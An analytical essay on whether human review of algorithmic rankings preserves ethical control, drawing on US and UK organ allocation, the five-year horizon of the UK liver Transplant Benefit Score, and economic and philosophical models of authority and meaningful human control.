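# Does human review of algorithmic shortlists preserve real ethical control?

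## Scores, shortlists and the final human decision

Many hospitals, employers, courts and welfare agencies make important decisions in two steps. First, a formula or an AI system scores each person or option and ranks them by score. Then, in a step called the sign-off, a human approves the top result, picks from the top few, or rejects the proposal.

Organ transplantation has left unusually good records of both the computer ranking and the human decision. In the United States, local non-profits called organ procurement organisations recover organs from people who have died. The organisation enters the donor's details into a national computer system, which produces a match run, a ranked list of compatible patients for each organ. The organisation then offers the organ to the hospital of the patient at the top. The transplant team accepts or declines, and if it declines, the offer moves to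 the next patient.

Katherine Screws, a Phoenix woman who lost her small intestine after a car crash in May 2022, waited three years for a transplant under this arrangement. Neergaard (2026) reported in *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* that the procurement organisation made nine offers for her during 2024 and that her transplant team declined them all, in part over technical preferences about how surgeons retrieve the organ. Screws then registered at a second hospital, in Washington, and had her transplant within weeks, with an intestine longer than surgeons usually use. Luck played a part, since nobody can predict when a suitable donor will appear, but the same national rules covered both hospitals, while different people decided whether to accept the offers.

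The people making the final decision clearly had power, but none of them had decided where Screws should rank on the list, or why. Do people still make the value judgments at this last step, or do they only confirm judgments that someone already built into the score?

### Where values enter the score

A patient enters the ranking only if a hospital first puts her on its waiting list, and each American transplant programme writes its own criteria for that. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) designs and runs US allocation. *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy*, a white paper its ethics committee revised in 2021, reviews the non-medical criteria, including life expectancy, substance use, adherence to treatment, imprisonment, immigration status and whether the patient has people to help after surgery. Programmes that require such help often want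 several helpers over a long period. The committee found little evidence that social support predicts how long a graft survives, and held that access to care should not depend on such support. Before any formula runs, a programme that turns away a patient who lives alone has weighed the best use of a scarce organ against fairness to people with few relatives. Another programme may weigh them differently, and a kidney specialist in ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) noted that patients whom one hospital refuses sometimes get a transplant elsewhere.

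Next, somebody chooses the outcome to predict, called the target variable. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, describes an employer who wants software to find good employees. "Good" could mean selling the most, or never arriving late. If people with an immigrant background live further from work on average and so arrive late more often, the punctuality target lowers their scores even when they do better work.

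In transplantation, the competing targets are urgency (how soon the patient will die without the organ), survival after the transplant, and benefit (how much the transplant improves survival). Three invented patients show how much these targets can conflict. The figures are expected years of life over the next five years.

| Patient | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
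| A | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| C | 3.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

If only one liver is available, ranking by urgency puts A first, ranking by benefit puts B first, and ranking by survival after the transplant puts C first. These rankings would differ even if every prediction in the table were perfectly accurate. Someone who wants to save the most years of life will prefer B, but someone who wants to save the most lives may prefer A, who will die within months without a transplant, because B has about a year in which another liver might become available.

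Real systems have settled this in different ways. *Organ Allocation and Transplantation*, by the economists Ashlagi and Roth (2026), describes two American approaches. The US allocates livers by urgency, estimated with a score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease). It gives urgency little weight in allocating kidneys, partly because dialysis keeps most patients alive, and directs the best fifth of kidneys towards the fifth of patients with the longest expected survival. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score ranks liver patients by predicted five-year survival with a transplant minus predicted survival without one. The American Medical Association's ethics code combines these aims in *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022), which gives priority first to avoiding premature death or extremely poor outcomes, then to the greatest change in quality of life.

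Most scores combine several factors, and the weights act as exchange rates between them. In US kidney allocation, Ashlagi and Roth note, 125 nautical miles of distance from the donor count as much as one year of waiting, and having donated an organ counts as much as four years. Medical data can inform these rates but cannot determine them, because they compare different kinds of things. Sometimes nobody writes the rates down. The old US lung rules sorted patients into tiers that put geographic zone ahead of medical urgency. When analysts calculated the weights those rules implied, distance from the donor hospital accounted for 81%, urgency on the waiting list for 7% and survival after the transplant for 3%, according to OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation*. When OPTN asked the transplant community in 2020 what the weights should be, respondents gave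 9.8% to placement efficiency, the category that now includes distance.

The next step is the cut-off, the rank or score below which candidates never reach the reviewer. Those above it form the shortlist. An employer may set the cut-off at ten names. A match run has no formal cut-off, and a single list can hold thousands of candidates, as LifeSource's *Organ allocation* (2025) explains. In practice, the cut-off is wherever someone accepts the organ. Among donors whose kidneys went to a recipient in 2024, the median number of offers was 6 for the best kidneys and 181 for the riskiest, according to Ashlagi and Roth's figures. A patient ranked 500th for a good kidney will usually never be considered by a human.

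Surgeons also set their own cut-offs in advance, such as a maximum donor age. Neergaard points out that a patient whose surgeon wants a donor under 40 will be missing from an older donor's match run even if the biology fits. These filters save hours while an organ deteriorates, but they occasionally exclude an organ that the surgeon would have accepted after seeing the details.

A transplant team that receives an offer reads about the donor's medical status, social history, laboratory tests and scans. American centres have an hour to answer a provisional offer, and give a final answer later if their patient is still in line. The donor information helps the team judge whether the organ suits their patient, but policy has already settled whether that patient comes ahead of the next one. *Is it really a list*, from UNOS, the organisation behind the matching software, likewise explains that OPTN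 policy sets the order and the transplant team decides on the offer. OPTN's *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* describes doctors' duty to their own patient alongside a duty of stewardship over the organs in the system. An offer for one named patient, with an hour to answer, mainly brings to mind the duty to that patient.

### Three forms of sign-off

What reviewers may do with the machine's proposal varies, and the differences matter more than the common phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

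Some reviewers approve or reject a single recommendation. For example, a bank employee reads a computer's credit assessment and then grants or refuses the loan. The employee can disagree with the assessment, but only about that customer, and does not see other applicants whom a different formula would have favoured.

Other reviewers choose from several options. A manager who receives five applications out of 400 can prefer any of the five for any reason, including reasons that don't affect the score, but can do nothing for the other 395. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a more refined method, in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a preset probability, and a human picks whenever the set holds more than one. On certain tasks, people did better when they had to stay within the set.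 But that guarantee requires a correct answer to exist, so no one can offer it to a reviewer who doubts that urgency should outrank benefit.

A transplant team can veto an organ for its patient, but the offer then goes automatically to the next candidate. The surgeon cannot send the organ to someone she thinks has a better claim, or move her own patient up the list. After each of the nine refusals on Screws's behalf, the match run determined who got the next offer.

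Doctors and procurement organisations can sometimes work around the ranking. Ashlagi and Roth cite research by Sweat (2023) on a 2018 change in heart allocation, after which doctors adjusted treatments in ways that gave their patients higher priority. Procurement organisations have some discretion over organs at risk of going to waste. They may use allocation out of sequence, which means skipping patients ranked higher on the match run.

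### Case-level and rule-level control

Each form of sign-off gives the reviewer some case-level control, which is the power to change the outcome for a particular person or option. Rule-level control is the power to set the score's target, weights, exclusions and cut-off. A surgeon with a veto has only case-level control, and a committee member who votes on the weights has only rule-level control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the standard terms for oversight to make a similar distinction between a human in the loop, who approves each decision, one on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

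Here, ethical control means that human value judgments affect who or what the process selects, whether people make those judgments when setting the rules or when reviewing the shortlist. A system can therefore leave its reviewers nearly powerless and remain under ethical control, provided people set the rules knowingly and can change them. Control can also fail at both levels, if nobody noticed what the weights implied and the reviewer approves the shortlist without questioning it.

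Sterz and colleagues give the most developed account of what a reviewer needs. In their view an oversight person is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same four conditions and adds advice on designing the job so that people stay motivated to do it. But Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness by how well oversight reduces risk. A reviewer might be excellent at catching dangerous errors and have no say over the values in the ranking. For values, three narrower questions do the work:

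1. Can the reviewer see the value judgment in the score?
2. Can the reviewer act on a different one?
3. Do reviewers in fact do so?

The old lung rules fail the question about seeing because a surgeon could read the tiers and still not know that distance carried 81% of the weight. On the question about acting, Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. A transplant veto does affect the patient at hand, but it is close to a pseudo-option for changing the order of the list.

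Counting overrides can help show whether reviewers act on different values from the algorithm's, but the counts are easy to misread. An override is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation or order. The override rate is the share of recommendations that humans depart from, and it means little without its denominator. American transplant centres refused about 38 million organ offers in 2022 and 2023, according to a count that Ashlagi and Roth cite. Because a centre often declines on behalf of many patients at once, the same conduct can also be counted as about 881,000 refusals, a total 43 times smaller. A refusal also doesn't change the order of the list, so even 38 million refused offers are weak evidence that anyone disputed the values behind that order.

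Low override rates are just as hard to interpret. The reviewers may agree with the score, or they may be deferring to it in cases they would have decided differently on their own. They may defer because of automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, or because they lack time. Telling agreement from deference requires some evidence of what the reviewer would have decided alone or with a different score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, varied which of two model scores reviewers saw and found no systematic shift in their decisions. Its authors caution that this does not establish that the reviewers were performing the oversight that policy assumes.

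### Two opposed starting views

Many people hold that a human with the last word keeps responsibility for the decision and can catch what a formula misses. This view has shaped policy widely, and laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. Sterz and colleagues describe the hope that people may be better than machines at bringing in ethical considerations and social norms, and at judging unusual cases. They also cite studies in which human operators spotted errors by automated systems. Transplantation offers examples that support this view. Ashlagi and Roth report that for 93% of deceased-donor kidneys in 2025, the first offer went out before surgeons had recovered the organ. Biopsy results and images could therefore reach the team only after the ranking existed, and somebody has to take them into account. The surgeon who accepted an unusually long intestine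 for Screws made a judgment about one body that no priority rule contained.

The opposing view is that the decision is made when the score is designed. The target, the weights and the cut-off have already eliminated nearly everyone before the reviewer gives a yes or no under time pressure. Zuiderveen Borgesius reports the concern that people will "rubber stamp" such decisions because they lack time, context or skills, and adds that they may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. Green (2021) takes this view furthest in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policy documents and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In his view, requiring oversight creates a "false sense of security" and helps to legitimise flawed systems. He would require institutions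 to produce evidence that human oversight works before relying on it. Sterz and colleagues also note the irony that organisations often adopt these systems to improve on human judgment, then appoint the same humans to supervise them.

The two sides disagree directly about responsibility. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility. If responsibility rests on these conditions, signing off at the end of the process does not by itself make someone responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. But people can feel less responsible than they are, and a defender of the final human decision could reply that such people need better choices, which is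 a reason to improve the sign-off rather than abandon it.

Separating factual errors from disagreements about values settles part of the dispute. When a surgeon declines a liver because it is damaged, she corrects the list on a matter of fact, and both sides can welcome that. They disagree about whether a surgeon who thinks the list has the wrong priorities can act on that belief by accepting or declining a liver, and about how often such surgeons try.

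## Theory: how much a final choice from a shortlist can change

A surgeon who disagrees with the priorities behind a ranking can act on her own priorities only through the options she is given. How much she can change depends on who is on the list, how much she knows about them and what happens if she refuses. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have studied different parts of this problem, and not all of their results support the view that she has little control.

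### Six patients and one liver

In this invented example, one liver is available for six patients. A score ranks them by the years of life a transplant would add over the next five years, the same limit the UK's liver score uses. The reviewer sees the top three and may choose any of them. She cares about the years a transplant would add over a whole lifetime, which would rank the patients very differently. Patients 4, 5 and 6 might be young people with slow-moving disease who, without a transplant, would probably survive most of the next five years but would die decades early.

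| Patient, in score order | Gain over five years | Gain over a lifetime | Best lifetime gain if the list stops here | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 9 | 9 | 0% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 11 | 11 | 8% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 10 | 11 | 8% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 28 | 28 | 79% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 33 | 33 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.9 | 20 | 33 | 100% |

If nobody intervened, patient 1 would get the liver and gain 9 years. The reviewer overrides the ranking and picks patient 2, who gains 11. Patient 5, two places below the cut-off, would have gained 33. By the reviewer's own standard, the best choice would have added 24 years to the default outcome (33 minus 9), and her override added 2, or about 8% of that.

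The general formula is:

Share recovered = (M(k) − v₁) / (M(n) − v₁)

Here n is the number of candidates and k the number on the list. The reviewer places a value of v₁ on the top-ranked candidate, and M(k) is the highest value she places on anyone in the top k. The formula doesn't apply if she already values the top-ranked candidate most, because no other choice could be better by her own values. The result is an upper limit, since it assumes that she knows every lifetime gain and never makes a mistake.

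An auditor would record this case as an override. If every case were like it, the reviewer would override all the recommendations she saw but recover only 8% of what she cared about.

Adding a third place to the list gains nothing, a fourth raises the share to 79% and a fifth raises it to 100%. But the example is harsh, because the score and the reviewer's values conflict. Suppose instead that the two are unrelated, and that her value for each candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere between a minimum and a maximum. The average gain available from the list, as a share of the average gain available from the whole pool, is then (k − 1)(n + 1) / ((k + 1)(n − 1)). For three patients out of six, this is 70%. For a manager who sees five of 400 applicants, it is still 67%, even though her favourite among all 400 has only a 1.25% chance of making the list, because any five applicants will usually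 include someone she likes a good deal.

So a short list most limits what the reviewer can achieve on values that conflict with the score. The list's composition can also matter more than its length. If the list of three kept two places for the highest scores and gave the third to the patient with the largest lifetime gain, the reviewer could recover all 24 years. She can't make that change herself, because it requires rule-level control.

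### Who has the information

If the screen shows only the five-year figures, the reviewer can't tell that patient 2 does better than patient 1 by her standard. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their model explains why someone can have the right to decide but rarely control the outcome.

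In the model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one project, or none, from several that look identical at first. At least one project would be very bad for each of them. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise the odds by working harder. An informed boss takes her favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α measures how well their interests agree. She could refuse, but that yields nothing, and if she picked another project blind she might land on a terrible one. So she approves his proposal. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect:

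E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

Suppose a score takes the subordinate's place and always yields a recommendation (e = 1), the reviewer has time to study one case in ten (E = 0.1), and the recommendation is worth on average 70% of her own best choice (α = 0.7). She can expect 73% of the most she could get. That is a decent result, but she has real authority in only one case in ten, although she signs all ten. She approves the other nine because that is sensible given what she knows, not because of automation bias or laziness.

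In the model, the benefit of a little more checking is proportional to 1 − αe. This factor is 0.3 with these numbers, and it would fall to 0.1 if the score fitted the reviewer's values better and α rose to 0.9. A reviewer who mostly agrees with a score therefore has little reason to look for the cases in which she would disagree. Overload and urgency also reduce checking. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with many subordinates learns less about each one's work, and that a boss who loses money by waiting investigates briefly or not at all. They mention thesis examiners who get involved only when the finished document arrives, and who usually have to accept it. An American transplant team with an hour to answer an offer is in a similar position.

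In the model, the boss has a reason not to interfere, because her subordinate works harder when she interferes less. That reason doesn't apply to software, whose performance doesn't depend on motivation. The model also overstates the reviewer's control, because an informed boss can choose any project, while even a perfectly informed reviewer can't choose an option below the cut-off.

The reviewer does have one useful tactic, which is to withhold approval. If a subordinate can prove what a project is worth, an uninformed boss can refuse to approve it until the subordinate shows that it isn't one of the harmful ones. A reviewer could likewise refuse to sign until she sees the lifetime figures, if she can wait.

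Aghion and Tirole also consider measuring real authority by how often bosses overrule subordinates, but they warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal won't make the proposal. The donor-age filters that transplant surgeons set in advance have a similar effect. They screen out offers based on the surgeon's preference, but these decisions aren't counted as refusals. A boss may also build a reputation for stepping in only when the stakes are high, which Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping. A low override rate could therefore come from a reviewer who has plenty of control but saves it for important cases.

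### What a refusal is worth

Many reviewers can only accept or reject one proposal, rather than choose among three patients, so their power depends on what happens if they reject it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed this situation for public spending in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, a bureau that wants the largest possible budget proposes a figure that voters must accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback fixed by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no money at all.

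In a simple example, a single voter wants a budget of 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejecting the bureau's proposal would leave the budget at 80, she will accept up to 120. If the fallback is 40, she will accept up to 160, and if it is zero, up to 200. She votes freely every time, but the worse the fallback is for her, the further the bureau can move the budget from what she wants.

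Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that proposes to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the larger the replacement voters will approve, even though standard cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same size whatever the old bridge's condition, as long as a new one is worth building. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will pass a plan that they would all prefer to scale back. Even a unanimous yes vote therefore shows only that people prefer the proposal to the fallback.

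The same goes for a single recommendation that a reviewer must approve or reject. Suppose the reviewer in the six-patient example can only accept or reject patient 1, and the liver goes to waste if she rejects him. She will accept, since 9 years are better than none, and she recovers nothing of the 24 years at stake. If a rejection sends the liver to patient 2, she will reject patient 1 and gain 2 years. If she could keep rejecting patients and knew who came next, she would reach patient 5 after four rejections. A real transplant surgeon can't do this, because she can refuse a liver only for her own patient.

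Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote and a bureau that knows exactly what the voters will tolerate and pushes them to that limit. A scoring algorithm doesn't adjust its proposals to the reviewer's limits. Its designers probably had no particular reviewer in mind, so its top candidate may happen to suit her well. The model carries over best on two points. The reviewer has only one source of proposals, and if she rejects them, she gets only the fallback. Institutions can change both by adding a second list, ranked by a different target, and by providing a tolerable fallback, which would make it easier to refuse.

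### When a shortlist helps the chooser

So far we have assumed that the reviewer knows exactly what she wants and recognises it on sight. Real reviewers make mistakes, and a shortlist can help them by leaving out bad options they might be tempted to choose.

In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) study an algorithm that shows its top k options to a human, who picks one. The options have one true ranking, which the algorithm and the human each see imperfectly. In the main model, each arrives at a given ranking with probability proportional to exp(−φd), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. They prove that if the human and the algorithm are equally accurate and make their errors independently, a list of two gives a better chance of finding the best option than either has alone.

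The gain can be modest. When the algorithm shortlists two of three options and φ = 1 for both the algorithm and the human, the model's formulas give each alone a 67% chance of picking the best option, and the two together a 69% chance. The algorithm usually keeps the best option on the list, and the human, who makes different errors, sometimes picks it when the algorithm ranked it second.

The benefit disappears if the human anchors on the algorithm's order. Donahue and colleagues prove that when she treats that order as the truth and adds her own errors to it, the pair always does worse than the algorithm alone. In the three-option case, the pair's chance of success drops to 55%, while a reviewer who always took the top option would match the algorithm's 67%. With weaker anchoring, a short list can still help. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly real reviewers anchor.

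The human's accuracy and the algorithm's don't matter equally. In the three-option case, a human with an accuracy of 1 gains from an algorithm with an accuracy as low as about 0.77, but an algorithm with an accuracy of 1.15 or more gains nothing from that human. Once the algorithm nearly always shortlists the best option, the result depends mostly on the person choosing. For questions of fact, the case for a human final choice is therefore strong when the reviewer is at least as accurate as the algorithm and knows different things, as may be true of a surgeon who has examined her own patient.

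The analysis so far assumes one correct ranking, which rules out disagreement about values. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*. In their model, the human has her own true ranking, which she sees imperfectly, and the algorithm has a different one. They found that she sometimes does better with an algorithm whose ranking differs from hers than with one whose ranking matches it.

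In the simplest example, Alice is choosing among three routes. She likes the first best, but one time in ten she mistakes the second for it. A mapping app shows her only the first and third. These aren't her own top two, but she now always gets the route she wants because the second isn't there to confuse her. If she cares only about getting her favourite, the best algorithm for her ranks it first and everything else in the reverse of her own order, because her favourite then tends to appear beside options she would never mistake for it.

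Song and colleagues prove that disagreement between the algorithm and the human reviewer helps her when it concerns the options she values least, but hurts her when it pushes her favourite down the ranking. If she is very error-prone, disagreement about options near the top also hurts her.

The three-patient shortlist in the six-patient example fails this test badly. The score ranks the reviewer's favourite, patient 5, fifth. Picking at random from all six patients would gain 18.5 years on average, while the best choice from the shortlist gains only 11, so her errors can't justify the shortlist, however many she makes. But a shortlist of patients 1, 3 and 5 would make her more likely to pick patient 5 than the full list would, because it leaves out patient 4, a close rival.

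One score usually has to serve many reviewers. Song and colleagues say that an algorithm achieves "uplift" if every type of user does better with it than alone. Maximising the total benefit can prevent uplift. For example, if 99% of users want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the algorithm with the highest total benefit ignores the 1%. A little randomness can help, because the few users who want an unusual option benefit when it occasionally appears, and everyone else can easily ignore it. When each user cares only about a single favourite, showing all the favourites achieves uplift as long as at least one option is nobody's favourite.

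They also ran simulations using about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, with menus offering three of five kinds and simulated errors in the diners' choices. Past a certain level of accuracy, the more accurately diners chose, the fewer of them benefited from any single menu. Experienced reviewers with settled and differing values may therefore have the least to gain from a common shortlist. Novices facing hundreds of options may gain a lot, as long as the list includes the options they would most want.

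### Meaningful human control

A reviewer chooses for someone else, so the reviewer's satisfaction is a poor test of the process. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask instead what kind of control keeps people responsible for what an automated system does. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. They argue that a person "in the loop" may still lack such control, for example because she has too little information or can't influence the steps that matter most morally. They propose two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

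Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The test is whether the outcome would have been different if the facts or the reasons had been different. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly, but it was detecting snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

To apply the test to the six patients, suppose patient 5's lifetime gain rises from 33 years to 60 while the five-year gain stays the same. The list doesn't change, and the reviewer still picks patient 2, so the process doesn't track the reason she cares about most. It may still satisfy the condition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to belong to designers, legislators or policy-makers. If a committee considered lifetime gain but deliberately chose five-year gain, perhaps because it distrusted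 longer forecasts, the ranking tracks the committee's reasons. The condition doesn't settle the moral question of whether the reviewer's reasons should count as well. Tracking also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a system can faithfully carry out bad values.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets both requirements, even though they meant no harm.

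Sign-off can easily split knowledge and responsibility in this way. A statistician may know that the score ignores everything after five years but regard the surgeon as the one who decides, while the surgeon may accept responsibility for the choice without knowing about this limit. Training could close the gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible. By the same reasoning, surgeons should learn about the time limit before the first offer arrives, and developers should make it easy to find.

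In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) applies both conditions to software that advises human decision-makers. In one of his cases, a human resources executive called Herbert rejects an applicant because an accredited hiring system recommended it. He doesn't know that the system is biased against Black women. Although Herbert's sign-off makes him look responsible for the discrimination, Kozlovski argues that he isn't to blame for it, can't explain it, and hasn't expressed his own values through it.

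Kozlovski doubts that the usual remedy, having the software explain itself, is enough. Sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they aren't equal either, as when someone chooses between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. If a system recommends patient A over patient B for a liver in a case like that, and cites A's age, the doctor still can't say why age outweighed everything in B's favour. Unless she can see the trade-offs inside the score, endorsing the recommendation doesn't express her own value judgments. A ranking can hide such cases, because it puts 2.6 above 2.4 whether or not the difference settles who should have the liver. Designers could have the system refer these cases to a human, but if they are common, the system would be much less useful.

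Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on human oversight usually centres on whether the operator, such as a judge, doctor or recruiter, uses good judgment. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person affected by the decision can understand it, question it and help to reshape it. Systems exercise authority over that person before any final decision when they turn need into a predicted cost or merit into a score, because these measures help determine which futures are open to her.

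Ji directs this objection at the oversight literature as a whole, and some of his main examples are people planning their own careers with AI advice, so it has to be extended somewhat to cover a patient on a waiting list. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could also answer part of it, since patients' reasons may be among those the system ought to track. The objection is stronger against tracing, which requires only a responsible person among those who design or use the system. A process could meet that condition even if patient 5 never learned that a list existed, or that a longer time horizon would have put her at the top. Ji also proposes a duty to acknowledge and repair the alternatives that a system closed off when its guidance fails. For shortlists, that would mean recording the people below the cut-off as well as the few the reviewer saw.

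## Design records: the UK liver Transplant Benefit Score

Until March 2018, doctors at a British transplant centre usually chose which of their own patients received a liver donated in their area. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, then moved most adult patients onto a single national list. For each liver, a computer now ranks these patients by their Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) and offers the liver to a named patient. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the patient's centre has 45 minutes to answer and can accept the liver only for that patient.

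The scheme covers livers from donors whom doctors declared dead using brain-stem tests. When a donor dies because the heart stops (circulatory death), the local centre still chooses the recipient.

People decided what the ranking should achieve long before it came into use. A working group formed in November 2013 looked for the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later it recommended ranking patients by how much a particular liver would extend their survival. The group exercised rule-level control, and readers can use committee papers from the following decade to check how well the formula met the group's aims.

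### How the score works

The statisticians write M2 for the patient's expected survival over the next five years with this particular liver, and M1 for her expected survival over the same five years on the waiting list. If S₂(t) is her chance of being alive after t years with the transplant and S₁(t) her chance without it, then:

TBS = M2 − M1 = ∫₀⁵ S₂(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt

Each integral is the average number of years lived, out of a maximum of five.

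Both forecasts come from Cox regression, a standard method in medical statistics. It starts with the survival curve of a reference patient, then raises or lowers the death rate for each way a real patient differs. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, defines the reference patient without cancer as a 51-year-old man who has alcohol-related liver disease, lives at home and has specified blood results. The original waiting-list model used records of 4,827 people who joined the list between 2006 and 2012, and the transplant model used 3,484 operations from the same years. Both models have separate versions for patients with liver cancer.

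The waiting-list model estimates how long people live without a transplant, but its data come from a system that gave transplants to the sickest patients. Those patients left the waiting-list data just when they were most likely to die. Treating them as ordinary dropouts would have made waiting look safer than it was, so the statisticians gave more weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list.

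The current policy lists 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood results, kidney support and tumour size, and six about the donor or the match, such as the donor's age and cause of death. Separate rules put several groups, starting with super-urgent patients, ahead of everyone the score ranks, and require patients to have a suitable blood group and weigh within 20 kilograms of the donor.

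The computer also makes a random draw for each liver, with a 90% chance of using the score and a 10% chance of using a separate list, ordered by waiting time, for people with "variant syndromes" such as unbearable itching. Predicted survival is a poor measure of what these patients would gain from a transplant, so the committee reserved them a share of livers that matches their share of people joining the list.

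### Why a five-year horizon favours older patients

Suppose a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old could both use the same liver. Without a transplant, the younger patient has a death rate of 25% a year and the older one 40%. With a transplant, the rates are 2% and 4%. These figures are invented, and to keep the sums simple they stay constant over time. At a death rate of r, the expected number of years lived over the next H years is then:

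(1 − e^(−rH)) / r

Over five years, the 30-year-old can expect 4.76 years with the liver and 2.85 without it, a gain of about 1.9. The 60-year-old can expect 4.53 years with it and 2.16 without it, a gain of about 2.4, and so ranks first. The results differ over longer periods.

| Horizon | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 60-year-old | First in line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.9 | 2.4 | 60-year-old |
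| 10 years | 5.4 | 5.8 | 60-year-old |
| 20 years | 12.5 | 11.3 | 30-year-old |

The order reverses after about 13 years. Real death rates rise with age, so a lifetime comparison would favour the younger patient by more than the table suggests. But extending the comparison from five years to ten would not change the order in this example.

In this example, both patients would survive most of the five years with a transplant, so their M2 values differ by only 0.2 years. Their M1 values differ by 0.7 years, so the score mostly favours whoever would die sooner without a liver.

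The same thing happens in the real score, according to *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, an essay by Narayanan, Wang and two other researchers who study the use of predictive algorithms. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so M2 comes to about 4.5 years for most groups. They conclude that the score mainly measures need, although predicted survival after the transplant was the main argument for adopting it. Ranking by need is a respectable ethical position, and the US liver system does it openly. The British working group, however, had chosen to rank by benefit, and the resulting score is much closer to a ranking by need.

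The designers chose five years because, as they explain in a passage that Narayanan and colleagues quote, five-year data "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. Even a five-year forecast was difficult for the waiting-list model, because most people on the list get a transplant, die or leave within two years. A lifetime forecast would require much more guesswork.

Still, the cap's ethical effect was predictable from the definition of the target variable. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group told the designers through official channels that a five-year limit would undervalue what younger patients stood to gain, and that the model did not account for the greater number of years lost when a younger person dies. Narayanan and colleagues could not find out why the warning had no effect. They note that a 2024 paper about the score lists the five-year cap as a limitation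 but does not mention that the cap lowers the priority of younger patients.

### How much younger patients lost

The issue became widely known in November 2023 through a *Financial Times* investigation, which Narayanan and colleagues summarise. It centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions including cystic fibrosis. She learned by accident that the score existed, and found that her liver doctors knew very little about it. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually used a web calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, had built with his team to work out how the score treated people her age. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

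Attia and colleagues, including Harrison, tested the effect of age in a modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in 2024. Seven patient organisations quote its main finding in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), their joint submission to an official review. The study measured urgency with the older UK End-Stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), which uses a few blood tests. Some older patients whose UKELD was too low to qualify for the waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with a UKELD above 60, which indicates severe disease. So the younger patients' low benefit scores did not simply mean they were less ill.

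That study compared scores, which only partly determine who gets a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's results paper for the scheme's first full financial year, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme*, gives some counts of actual transplants. Of 205 patients aged 17 to 39 on the list, 91 (44%) received one of the livers studied, compared with 208 of 379 patients in their sixties (55%).

Trivedi's statement is therefore too strong if it means that younger adults could not get a liver, though some of the 91 may have received one that other centres had declined. The 11-point gap is real but isn't adjusted for how ill the patients were. These counts are better evidence than the modelling study about who received a transplant, but weaker evidence about the formula.

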